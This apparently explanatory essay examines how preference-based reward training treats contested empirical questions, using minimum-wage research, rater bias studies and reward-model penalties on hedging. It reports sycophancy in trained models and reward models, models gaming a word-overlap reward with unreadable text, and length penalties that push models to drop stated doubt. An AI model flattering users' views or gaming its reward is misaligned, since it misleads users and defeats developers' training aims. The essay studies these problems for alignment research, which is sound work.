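# Rewarding AI answers to empirical questions on which experts disagree

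## What a contested empirical question is, and how feedback becomes reward

Companies that build AI assistants train their language models partly on judgments of quality. A rater, either a person or a model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. This method has worked well for teaching tone, format and helpfulness, but it is harder to apply to factual questions on which experts disagree, such as whether eating less red meat protects the heart. A rater comparing two answers to such a question may choose based only on a prior belief. Research on this problem looks for feedback that rewards a model for describing the state of the evidence, including its uncertainty, whatever the rater's own view.

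A model might give three answers to the question of whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment among low-paid workers. The first is a confident yes, because employers buy less of what costs more and the studies confirm it. The second is a confident no, because decades of research have found no job losses. The third is that most published American estimates show some job losses, that the typical loss is small compared with the pay gained, and that economists still dispute whether low-paid workers as a whole lose any jobs. A rater has to decide which answer deserves the reward.

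Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, found economists summarising the same body of research on minimum wages in conflicting ways. Some called it well established that higher minimum wages do not reduce employment, some described mixed evidence centred on zero, and some said that most evidence points to job losses. To learn which summary was accurate, Neumark and Shirley gathered 70 papers, going back to 1992, that use differences in minimum wages within the United States. They asked the researchers who wrote 57 of these papers which estimate best captured each paper's conclusion, and received 48 replies. Of the estimates in their final set, 79.2 per cent were negative, and 46.2 per cent were both negative and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They did not try to judge which studies were sound.

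Counting positive and negative estimates does not measure the size of the effect. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, divide the percentage change in a group's employment by the percentage change in its average pay caused by the policy. Across 72 published studies, the median ratio was −0.13, which means job losses cancel about 13 per cent of the earnings low-paid workers would otherwise have gained. Dube and Zipperer also object that Neumark and Shirley mix two kinds of elasticity, which makes the sizes of the estimates hard to interpret.

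The two reviews conflict less than their tone suggests, since most estimates can fall below zero while the typical one stays close to it. They do part company over the workers who matter most to the question. Neumark and Shirley find that studies of directly affected workers point even more strongly to job loss; Dube and Zipperer's median for 21 studies of broad low-wage groups is 0.02, or no loss at all. (The two sets of studies are not the same, which is part of the trouble.)

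New data have not ended the argument. After California introduced a $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, a July 2025 study led by the economist Jeffrey Clemens estimated that the industry's employment fell by 2.7 per cent, according to a critical post in The Sling. Another working paper, *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, ran 32 versions of the analysis and obtained ratios of employment change to wage change from −0.29 to +0.26. With a wage gain of about 7 per cent, that range runs from roughly 2 per cent fewer jobs to 2 per cent more. In September 2026, *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) re-examined the research designs and data sources behind two prominent papers that had found little or no effect.

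So the rater should prefer the third answer because it describes the research correctly, not because it sounds moderate. "The evidence is mixed and nobody knows" sounds just as moderate, but Neumark and Shirley's count is evidence against it. A rater can reward the third answer for its accuracy only if the rater, or whoever instructs the rater, knows what the research contains.

### Which questions count as contested

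A contested empirical question is a question about how the world is that informed experts answer differently because the evidence does not settle it.

A question is not contested in this sense if experts agree on the answer, even when the public argues about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the question of who was president of the United States in 2006. A model should answer "George W. Bush" without qualification, and a rater should mark down any answer that expresses doubt.

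Questions of value are not contested empirical questions either. Whether a legislature ought to raise the minimum wage depends on how much weight one gives the workers who gain, the workers who lose their jobs, and the owners and customers who pay. Two economists could agree on the figure of 13 per cent and still vote differently. A single sentence often contains both an empirical claim and a value judgment. Dube and Zipperer call an effect small when their ratio is less negative than −0.4, and they concede that any such cut-off is partly subjective. A rater who rejects the word "small" has not yet found a factual error, because the measured ratio may still be correct.

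Contested questions are most easily confused with questions that have an answer the rater cannot check. For example, a rater with ten minutes and no access to the paper cannot say what share of the estimates in Neumark and Shirley's collection is negative, but more time, a search tool or a specialist would produce the answer. None of these would settle whether the minimum wage reduces employment, because the researchers who disagree about it already have time, tools and training. A developer can therefore fix the first problem by equipping raters better, but on a contested question even ideal raters would have no settled answer to mark against.

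Whether a question counts as contested also depends on how it is worded and when it is asked. "Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?" doesn't specify which workers, how large a rise or over what period, so experts who appear to disagree may have different cases in mind. A question can stop being contested as evidence accumulates, or become contested again when someone finds a fault in the studies that seemed to settle it.

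### From comparisons to a reward

The standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, follows a recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. In Lambert's account, developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it responds as an assistant. They then ask raters which of two answers they prefer, and use these comparisons to train a reward model that can score answers no rater has seen. The reward model is usually a copy of the assistant with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

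The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 0.85 gives about 70 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. A high score therefore has no absolute meaning and does not measure how true an answer is.

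The score reflects whatever influenced the raters' votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the reward model approximates human preferences and that the true reward remains unobserved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the reward model as a proxy, one that reflects the aspects of a response the annotator happened to use. Among the minimum-wage answers, one rater may vote for the better sourcing, another for the firmer tone, and a third for the conclusion he already held. The formula combines all these votes into one number. It gives a gap of zero when every rater is indifferent, and also when the raters split into two equal camps, each certain that the other is wrong.

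A model under strong pressure to raise an imperfect score will find the imperfections. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recalls that when researchers rewarded text for sharing words with a reference text, models produced unreadable strings that scored very well. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Write q(A) for the probability that the starting model gives answer A, and p(A) for the probability after training. Training then raises the average of

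r(A) − β · log(p(A) / q(A))

over the answers the model produces. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and β sets the price of drifting. Lambert derives the best possible solution, in which p(A) is proportional to q(A) · exp(r(A)/β). For two answers this gives

p(A) / p(B) = (q(A) / q(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

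On contested questions, this formula can turn a moderate majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model when β is small. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer the confident no to the careful summary, and that the starting model gives the two equally often. The fitted score gap is log(70/30), about 0.85. With β equal to 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' split, giving seven confident answers for every three careful ones. With β equal to 0.1, the odds become (70/30)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. These numbers are only an illustration, and real training stops short of this optimum. The penalty slows the shift whether or not the favoured answer is true. If the starting model already leaned towards the confident no, a heavy penalty would help to keep it there.

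### Marking against written criteria

Developers can also replace the overall preference with a list of separately checkable criteria, each worth points, often called a rubric. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts without a clearly verifiable answer. One of his example prompts asks a museum curator for five obscure artefacts, and its criteria include whether the response names exactly five and whether each comes from a different culture and period. He also reproduces a template for science questions that calls for 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights from 1 to 5 for things an answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A language model can mark the answer, and the total serves as the reward.

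For the minimum wage, one criterion might give points for stating that most published American estimates of the effect on employment are negative, another might give points for stating the typical size, and a third might deduct points for claiming that economists agree. A rater who is sure that minimum wages destroy jobs can still see whether an answer contains these statements, which is an improvement over asking which answer is better. But part of the difficulty remains, because whoever chooses the criteria and weights also has opinions. The science template also relies on an ideal reference answer for writing the criteria, and a contested question doesn't have one. The nearest substitute is an evidence record, a dated document that states the main findings on the question, how certain they are, and what experts believe.

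### What to reward without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward correctness directly by having a program compare the final result with a known solution or run the code against tests. Lambert's example of the opposite case is a pair of poems about an optimistic goldfish, which have no answer key and can be judged only by preference. The minimum-wage question falls between the two. It has a true answer, as does the question about the presidency in 2006, but nobody can give the grader an answer key.

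Declaring the majority view correct would not solve the problem, because someone would first have to decide whose majority counts. On this question, most published estimates are negative, but the answers of a panel of economists polled in 2015 centred on "uncertain". Rewarding the majority view would also train the model to state as fact a claim that experts still dispute, and to keep doing so if the evidence later turned against it.

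Much of an answer's account of the evidence can still be checked. Experts disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, but a grader can check whether 79.2 per cent of Neumark and Shirley's estimates are negative. A reward can therefore depend on how well the answer represents the state of knowledge, which involves three aims. The answer should summarise the main findings accurately, including their size and direction. It should express as much doubt as the evidence warrants, and in the right places. It should also treat minority positions fairly. A minority position is an answer that a smaller part of the relevant experts hold and support with arguments the others recognise as serious.

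An answer can meet one of these aims and fail another. It might report the 79.2 per cent correctly but then conclude that there is a 79 per cent chance of job losses. The summary would be accurate, but the uncertainty would be wrong. A share of estimates is not a probability, because studies reuse the same data and journals may prefer some results to others. Blanket hedging, which means expressing equal doubt about every claim, never overstates confidence but conveys almost nothing about what the studies found.

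A rater's single preference has to cover both fairness and accuracy. Suppose most economists came to accept that a higher minimum wage causes a small loss of jobs, while a few still held that it causes none, because employers with the power to hold wages down can absorb the increase without dismissing anyone. An answer that omitted the minority's argument would report the majority finding correctly but treat the minority unfairly. An answer that gave the two positions equal length and equal confidence would commit false balance, by presenting them as equally supported when the evidence favored one. The rater has to weigh one fault against another, and the recorded choice does not show how the rater weighed them.

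## How raters' own beliefs get into the reward

Raters already have beliefs about a question when they judge whether an answer should have included a minority argument or whether including it would have created false balance. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that such prior beliefs affect how people judge evidence, and that scientific training does not remove the effect.

### Judging evidence by its conclusion

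For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies the psychologists had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half of the students, the psychologists swapped the results between the two designs so that neither method was tied to one conclusion. Supporters still judged the study that found deterrence to be better conducted and more convincing, while opponents favoured the other study. Both groups also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views. Later researchers have had more trouble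 reproducing that strengthening than the slanted ratings, which are the more relevant finding for preference data.

In a similar test on scientists, Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. Reviewers rated the same methods lower and were less willing to recommend publication when the results contradicted the journal's theoretical outlook. They also agreed poorly with one another. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they served, and only a small group read each version, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

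Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, studied advanced science students and then practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and among the students the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. Koehler also found that the effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Choosing between two whole answers is about as general a judgment as a rater can make, so it may be especially open to this effect.

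Koehler pointed out that some of this may be rational. Suppose a rater is 90 per cent sure that minimum wages cost jobs. He thinks half of all studies are sound, that a sound study gets the direction right nine times in ten, and that an unsound one gets it right half the time. By Bayes' rule, he should give a study that finds job losses a 62 per cent chance of being sound, and a study that uses the same method but finds none only a 26 per cent chance. A rater with the opposite belief should reverse the two figures. Neither has reasoned badly, but the developer who collects their votes learns about their prior beliefs. If the model then cites the discounted study as weak evidence, the prior belief has been counted twice.

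### The same pattern in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for a source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already think, in the human comparisons that developers use for training. They had a language model label how the two answers in each pair differed, such as which was more truthful, more assertive, or closer to the user's views, and then used the labels to predict which answer the human chose. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this result as a sign that human judgments contribute to sycophancy, and applies the same reasoning to shifts in a rater's state.

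Reward models have improved since then but still have this tendency. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, four near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. They took questions on which a reward model already scored the correct option highest, and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. An unbiased model would never then score the user's wrong answer highest. The older model did so 63 per cent of the time, the best of the newer ones 24 per cent, and another newer one 58 per cent.

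These experiments used questions with known answers and measured agreement with the user. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the user also chose between the answers, so the user's view and the rater's view were the same. The two can differ when raters judge other people's conversations. A tester can detect that a model has been trained to agree with users by asking it about the minimum wage twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and comparing the answers. This test misses a model that has learned its raters' opinion, because the model gives the same slanted answer both times.

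The claim that raters' beliefs about contested questions influence their choices between AI answers is therefore an inference from two bodies of evidence. The inference is reasonable because rating an answer about the death penalty is close to what the students did in 1979. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### How a small tilt grows

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters believe A, that 40 per cent believe B, and that each rater prefers the answer that fits his belief 80 per cent of the time. Answer A then collects votes from most of its believers and from a few of its opponents:

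0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

A reward model that fits these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula scores A higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If the two answers were equally likely before training and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the odds of A at the optimum given earlier are exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11 to 1. The trained model therefore gives A about 92% of the time.

More generally, if a fraction f of raters believe A and each follows his belief with probability s, A's share of the votes is

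1/2 + 2(f − 1/2)(s − 1/2)

The tilt disappears if the pool splits evenly or if raters ignore their beliefs. The results below are for f fixed at 60 per cent.

| Rater picks the answer that fits his belief | A's share of votes | A's share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 80% | 56% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
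| 100% | 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At a low penalty weight, a vote of 52 to 48 is enough to make one position the model's usual answer, even though it would look like a tie in most audits of preference data.

The calculation leaves out the careful summary, which is the answer a developer wants. Suppose each rater prefers his own side's confident answer to the summary 70 per cent of the time, and prefers the summary to the other side's confident answer equally often. In the same pool, A beats the summary with 54 per cent of the votes, and the summary beats B by the same margin. At β = 0.1, three answers that began equally likely end up at about 81 per cent for A, 16 per cent for the summary and 3 per cent for B. Dividing the pool evenly between the two sides would remove the tilt towards A by making all three scores equal, but accuracy would still add nothing to the summary's score.

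This calculation uses invented figures of 60, 70 and 80 per cent. It assumes that the answers differ only in how well they fit the rater's belief, though in practice a clearer or better-sourced answer could easily overcome a lead of 0.24. It also assumes that the reward model has seen enough comparisons to recover the true vote shares, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The effect of the penalty weight, β, also depends on the scale of the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so 0.1 can be a light penalty with one reward model and a heavy one with another.

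The calculation also treats a rater's belief as stable, and it may not be. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Random inconsistency would move s towards one half and shrink the tilt, but they found that the inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Judgments about harm are judgments of value, and raters may be steadier about facts.

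*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general case, also assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. Whether training makes a model agree more often depends on the covariance between agreeing and scoring well across the answers the starting model would write. To a first approximation, agreement rises if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the rest. In the example above, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.06, which matches the rise from 50 to 56 per cent at β = 1. (The approximation fails at β = 0.1, where it predicts a share above 100 per cent.) A developer could estimate the difference in average scores before training by sampling answers and scoring them. The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would prevent the rise in agreement, but leaves measuring its benefit to later work.

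### The penalty on doubt

Raters with opposite beliefs may still share a dislike of hesitant answers. Both groups would then rate a careful summary lower, so balancing the pool of raters would not cancel the effect.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched the datasets behind one open reward model for phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I'm not sure", and phrases that strengthen it. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02 per cent of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9 per cent less often than plain text. They also slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text. If the 9 per cent means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the score gap is 0.18, and at β = 0.1 a plain and a hedged answer that started out equally likely would end up at about 86 to 14. The comparison is observational, and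 hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

Zhou and colleagues removed that doubt by testing the reward model itself, the same DeBERTa model that appears in *One Bias After Another*. They gave it questions about capital cities and varied only the opening of the reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. With a gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that plain text wins more than 99 times in 100. The human votes were much less lopsided, although they concerned different and more varied texts.

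Language models that stand in for human raters also tend to penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had five of them mark replies to questions against reference answers. Adding hedges to correct replies written by GPT-4 cut the share that GPT-4o marked correct from 92.7 to 73.7 per cent, and the share that a small Llama model marked correct from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, marking slightly more of the hedged replies correct. In a separate comparison without reference answers, a larger Llama model preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6 per cent of cases, but in only 22.8 per cent once GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

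Hedging barely affected the nine human judges in the same study, whose accuracy was 87.3 per cent on plain replies and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones. The sample was small, with 100 questions in each condition, but the judges had the reference answer in front of them, which may explain the contrast with Zhou's data. Someone who can check a claim doesn't need to judge it by the speaker's confidence. On a contested question, raters can't check the answer this way unless they have an evidence record to use instead.

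Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence stated in numbers instead of phrases. They added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels the better answer in each pair "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". When two copies of the same answer differed only in stated confidence, ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, preferred the high-confidence copy for 97 per cent of chosen answers and 87 per cent of rejected ones. It ranked the rejected answer above the chosen one in 8 per cent of pairs when neither had a confidence score, and in 59 per cent when the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen one a low score.

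They proposed two repairs. One uses existing preference data to retrain the reward model, so that it scores high confidence above low confidence on chosen answers, and low above high on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and calculates

r′ = r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5)

where r is the bare score, m is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence raises the reward of an answer that scores above average and lowers the reward of one that scores below. In tests on questions with known answers, both methods reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On one set of school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model cut the gap by 6.44 points while accuracy rose by 2.73.

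Both repairs use the raters' preference in place of correctness. Neither needs an answer key, which makes them look attractive for contested questions. But if 60 per cent of raters believe A and vote accordingly, A scores above average, and both repairs reward the model for stating A with confidence. A repair that improves calibration in arithmetic could therefore worsen the amplification on questions about the minimum wage.

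### Finding the penalty inside the reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal representation of an answer. They began with the ranking that a competent reward model ought to produce. A correct direct answer should score at least as high as the same answer with a hedge, followed by a wrong answer with a hedge, and then a wrong answer without one. They made the hedged versions by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the answer, and used four collections of questions covering school mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and general reasoning.

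All five models violated the ranking. The researchers counted how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, then counted again after hedging only the correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The older DeBERTa model lost 9.4 points and the four newer ones lost between 22.6 and 30.6. The older model's smaller loss doesn't show that it handles hedging better, because it did no better than chance on the mathematics problems even before the hedging was added. On the academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46.3 per cent of the time.

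The reward model Skywork-Llama-8B scored direct answers above hedged ones almost as often when doubt was justified as when it was not. On the same academic questions, the direct version of the correct answer beat the hedged version 99.7 per cent of the time when the model had ranked the options correctly, and 98.6 per cent of the time when it had not. A preference for directness would make sense if it were limited to questions where the model ranked the options correctly.

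Fein and colleagues used a probe, a direction in the space of the reward model's internal activations, to find where the model represents hedging. As a reward model reads an answer, it builds up a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts the final list, h, into a score. The researchers collected these lists for hundreds of answers, each with and without the hedge, and averaged each group. They then subtracted the average without the hedge from the average with it and scaled the difference to length one. The result, p, points from directness towards hedging.

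The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

When α is 1, h′ has no component in the hedging direction. If the last layer is linear, and the score is therefore w · h plus a constant, the correction subtracts α(p · h)(w · p) from the score. The adjustment is large when h strongly marks the answer as hedged or direct and the last layer weights that direction heavily. The correction doesn't require retraining the reward model or changing the rest of the training process.

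After correction, the average penalty for hedging nearly vanished, with the loss of accuracy ranging from −3.6 to 1.8 points across the five models. The preference for directness also began to depend on whether the reward model was right. On the academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher 65.4 per cent of the time when it had ranked the options correctly and 33.7 per cent when it had not. The difference was less clear in some cases, such as the mathematics problems, where one model still favoured direct answers 60.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

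Fein and colleagues also found that the correction left average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, unchanged at 70.1 per cent. When it changed the model's choice on that test, a separate language model rated the newly favoured answers as more uncertain, at 3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale. So the probe picked up more than the single phrase used to build it, though the shift is modest.

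### What the correction leaves in place

Removing the penalty on doubt does not by itself reward a model for expressing doubt in the right place. The hedges in these experiments cover a whole answer and refer to the speaker's own ignorance. A model that summarized the minimum-wage evidence well would state firmly that most published American estimates are negative, and express doubt only about whether low-paid workers as a whole lose jobs. Fein and colleagues tested mainly on questions with verifiable answers, which they list as a limitation. Their correction might treat "economists still dispute this" as hedging, or it might miss it. If it only removed the penalty on doubt, a model could make the opposite mistake and hedge everything.

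The strength of the correction also needs tuning. In another experiment, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured how well the label a reward model scored highest correlated with the model's own accuracy on the question. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, the best result in the experiment. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation almost disappeared in every model. The researchers could choose the right strength because they knew the answers. Since the answers to contested questions aren't known, a developer would have to choose the strength on settled questions and hope that it carries over.

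Fein and colleagues also built a probe for agreement with users and removed that direction, but this did not work well. On general reasoning questions, one model went along with wrong suggestions almost as often as before (52.4 per cent, down from 55.4). Its rate of accepting a right suggestion where it would otherwise have erred fell from 78.0 to 19.6 per cent. Deference to a mistaken user and openness to a correct one seem to share the same internal signal. The problem is worse on a contested question, because nobody can label the user's suggestion as right or wrong.

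They also did not train a language model against the reward with the doubt penalty removed, so the effect on finished models is unknown. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Fein's, trained a small Llama model for 600 steps against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model whose accuracy a hedge had lowered by 27.1 points. The trained model's stated confidence did not rise. A bias that is clear in a reward model's scores may therefore not show up in the trained model's behaviour, at least in a short run.

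They then added a penalty on long answers, a common fix for a different bias. At the heaviest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Hedges add words, so a model penalized for length can shorten its answers by leaving them out. Accuracy on open trivia questions also fell, from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked.

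## Deciding whether experts disagree, and about what

Fein and colleagues could tune their correction because they knew which answers were right. On a contested question, a developer has to know whether experts share the doubt that a model expresses. A model should say that researchers still disagree about minimum wages, but not about whether smoking causes lung cancer. So someone has to sort the questions before anyone writes grading criteria for them. On a settled question, the model should give the answer. On a leaning question, where most experts favour one answer and a serious minority does not, it should give the favoured answer and the case against it. On a fully contested question, it should describe the disagreement.

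### Two tests of controversy

Teachers face a similar problem. They can teach one answer to a question as correct, or set out the positions and let the class judge. Philosophers of education have long argued about when each approach is right.

The simplest test, called the behavioural test, counts an issue as controversial whenever people disagree about it. The philosopher Michael Hand rejects this test because it counts too many issues as controversial. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a student guide to Hand's argument, gives the example of people who deny that the earth is round, since no teacher would treat the question as open because of them. Petrovic's *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* (2016) makes the same point about Holocaust denial, and asks how many people would have to disagree before a topic counted as controversial.

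Hand's own test, the epistemic criterion, treats an issue as controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, applies this to teaching. Teachers should teach as true what people know to be true. If nobody knows whether a claim is true, but it has enough support to be a live option, they may teach it as possibly true. Tillson criticizes Hand's two main arguments but keeps the criterion for claims where a mistaken belief does serious harm. Many questions people ask AI models about drugs and diet involve such claims.

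The history of tobacco shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up a research committee whose scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, maintained for years that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1969 memo from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, contains the sentence "Doubt is our product." By the behavioural test, whether smoking causes lung cancer stayed controversial for as long as a company could pay someone to disagree. Counting only experts does not solve this problem, because Little was a respected cancer researcher, and R. A. Fisher, the most eminent statistician of his day, also rejected the causal claim.

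Fisher suggested that some people's genes might incline them both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much this explanation demanded. Suppose that a share p of smokers and a smaller share q of non-smokers carry some hidden factor, that the factor multiplies the risk of cancer by R, and that smoke itself does nothing. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

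(1 + p(R − 1)) / (1 + q(R − 1))

which stays below p/q however large R is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among them, and nobody had found such a factor. Fisher's view was reasonable in 1950 and much harder to defend after 1959. By Hand's criterion, then, the question was open for some years and closed while the companies were still campaigning, which seems the right result.

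Hand's criterion is hard to apply because only someone who understands the epidemiology can see that the dissenters' argument has failed, whereas anyone can count dissenters. Petrovic objects that Hand needs to explain where the standards of reason come from and why everyone should accept them. He also reports a stronger objection from Brett Bertucio, who argues that the influence of power makes the criterion collapse into something like the behavioural test. Hand's *Revisited* (2026) surveys the objections of the past two decades and answers at length the one he calls the value worry.

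Both tests are useful for sorting training questions. Disagreement among experts is easy to detect and is a good reason to look further, but the quality of the dissenters' argument should decide how a question is classified. It also matters whether the public is part of the dispute. Robertson, whose scheme the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, separates disputes between experts and much of the public from disputes solely among experts, in which the public has little stake or emotional investment. Raters will rarely hold strong prior beliefs about a dispute that only specialists follow. The minimum wage divides both experts and the public, so questions about it are hard to sort and to rate.

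### Asking the experts

The best-known surveys of expert opinion in economics come from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the IGM Forum, which sends short statements to a standing panel of prominent economists. Panellists answer "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" or "strongly disagree", and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In 2013, one statement was that raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $9 per hour would "make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find ...", and no panellist strongly agreed or strongly disagreed.

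| Answer | All 38 panellists | The 34 who answered with a view or "uncertain" | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 34% | 38% | 40% |
| Uncertain | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| Disagree | 32% | 35% | 38% |
| No opinion or no answer | 11% | | |

These percentages correspond to 13 economists who agreed, 12 who disagreed and 9 who were uncertain. By any test based on counting, the question is contested.

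To weight the answers, the pollster adds up the confidence of everyone who holds a position and divides by the total confidence of everyone who answered. Agreement rises from 34 to 40 per cent in the weighted results, mostly because they leave out the four economists who gave no view. The weights themselves mainly reduce the uncertain share, from 26 to 22 per cent, which implies that the uncertain economists reported about a fifth less confidence than the others. An economist who is quite sure that the evidence is inconclusive ought to count in full, but someone who has just answered "uncertain" may naturally report low confidence.

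Reported confidence also depends on who is reporting it. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the panel's answers up to October 2012. Other things being equal, economists with doctorates from Chicago reported confidence about 1.5 points higher than those with doctorates from Berkeley. Specialising in the topic added only 0.7 points. Men were about 8 percentage points less likely than women to answer "uncertain". pstblog (2016) found that confidence rose with a vote's distance from the panel's median view, although this pattern was mostly due to 25 of the 7,024 votes. The unweighted shares are safer for deciding whether a question is contested.

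How much disagreement a survey finds depends on what counts as disagreement. Gordon and Dahl report that only 6 per cent of answers opposed the consensus across 80 statements, but they treated "uncertain" as compatible with either side. When they counted only identical answers as agreement, 30 per cent of answers differed from the most common one. They also found much less uncertainty and dissent on topics with a large academic literature, and concluded that experts come close to full agreement once enough research exists. The poll on a $9 minimum wage, taken after the period they studied, does not fit that conclusion well, since few questions in economics have a larger literature.

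Another problem is that the panel's designers wanted distinguished economists in general, with no special focus on labour markets. They drew members equally from seven leading departments and included different generations and political persuasions. When the Clark Center later asked its European panel about a $15 minimum wage in the United States, Carol Propper of Imperial College wrote that she did not know enough about wage levels to answer. Ten of the 48 members did not respond, including Christopher Pissarides, who won a Nobel prize for research on labour markets.

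Gordon and Dahl infer that panellists who skip a question are usually busy, and no less sure of their views than those who answer. But a few absences matter in a group this small. In the 2013 poll, Michael Greenstone wrote that the evidence "pretty decisively" showed no effect on employment, and Caroline Hoxby wrote that wages for low-skilled workers were already too high for the market to clear. Neither answered the Clark Center poll on a $15 minimum wage in 2015. Most recipients of a mailed survey may never reply, and people with strong views could easily be overrepresented among those who do.

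Experts may also follow one another. If the errors of every pair among n experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Forty experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth about eight independent ones. For comparison, Gordon and Dahl found an average correlation of 0.083 between panellists' answers. Some of that may come from reading the same good studies, which is no fault, and a survey cannot separate this from imitation. They found no sign of rival camps, and two younger economists were, if anything, less likely to agree with each other than two from different generations, which counts a little against simple herding.

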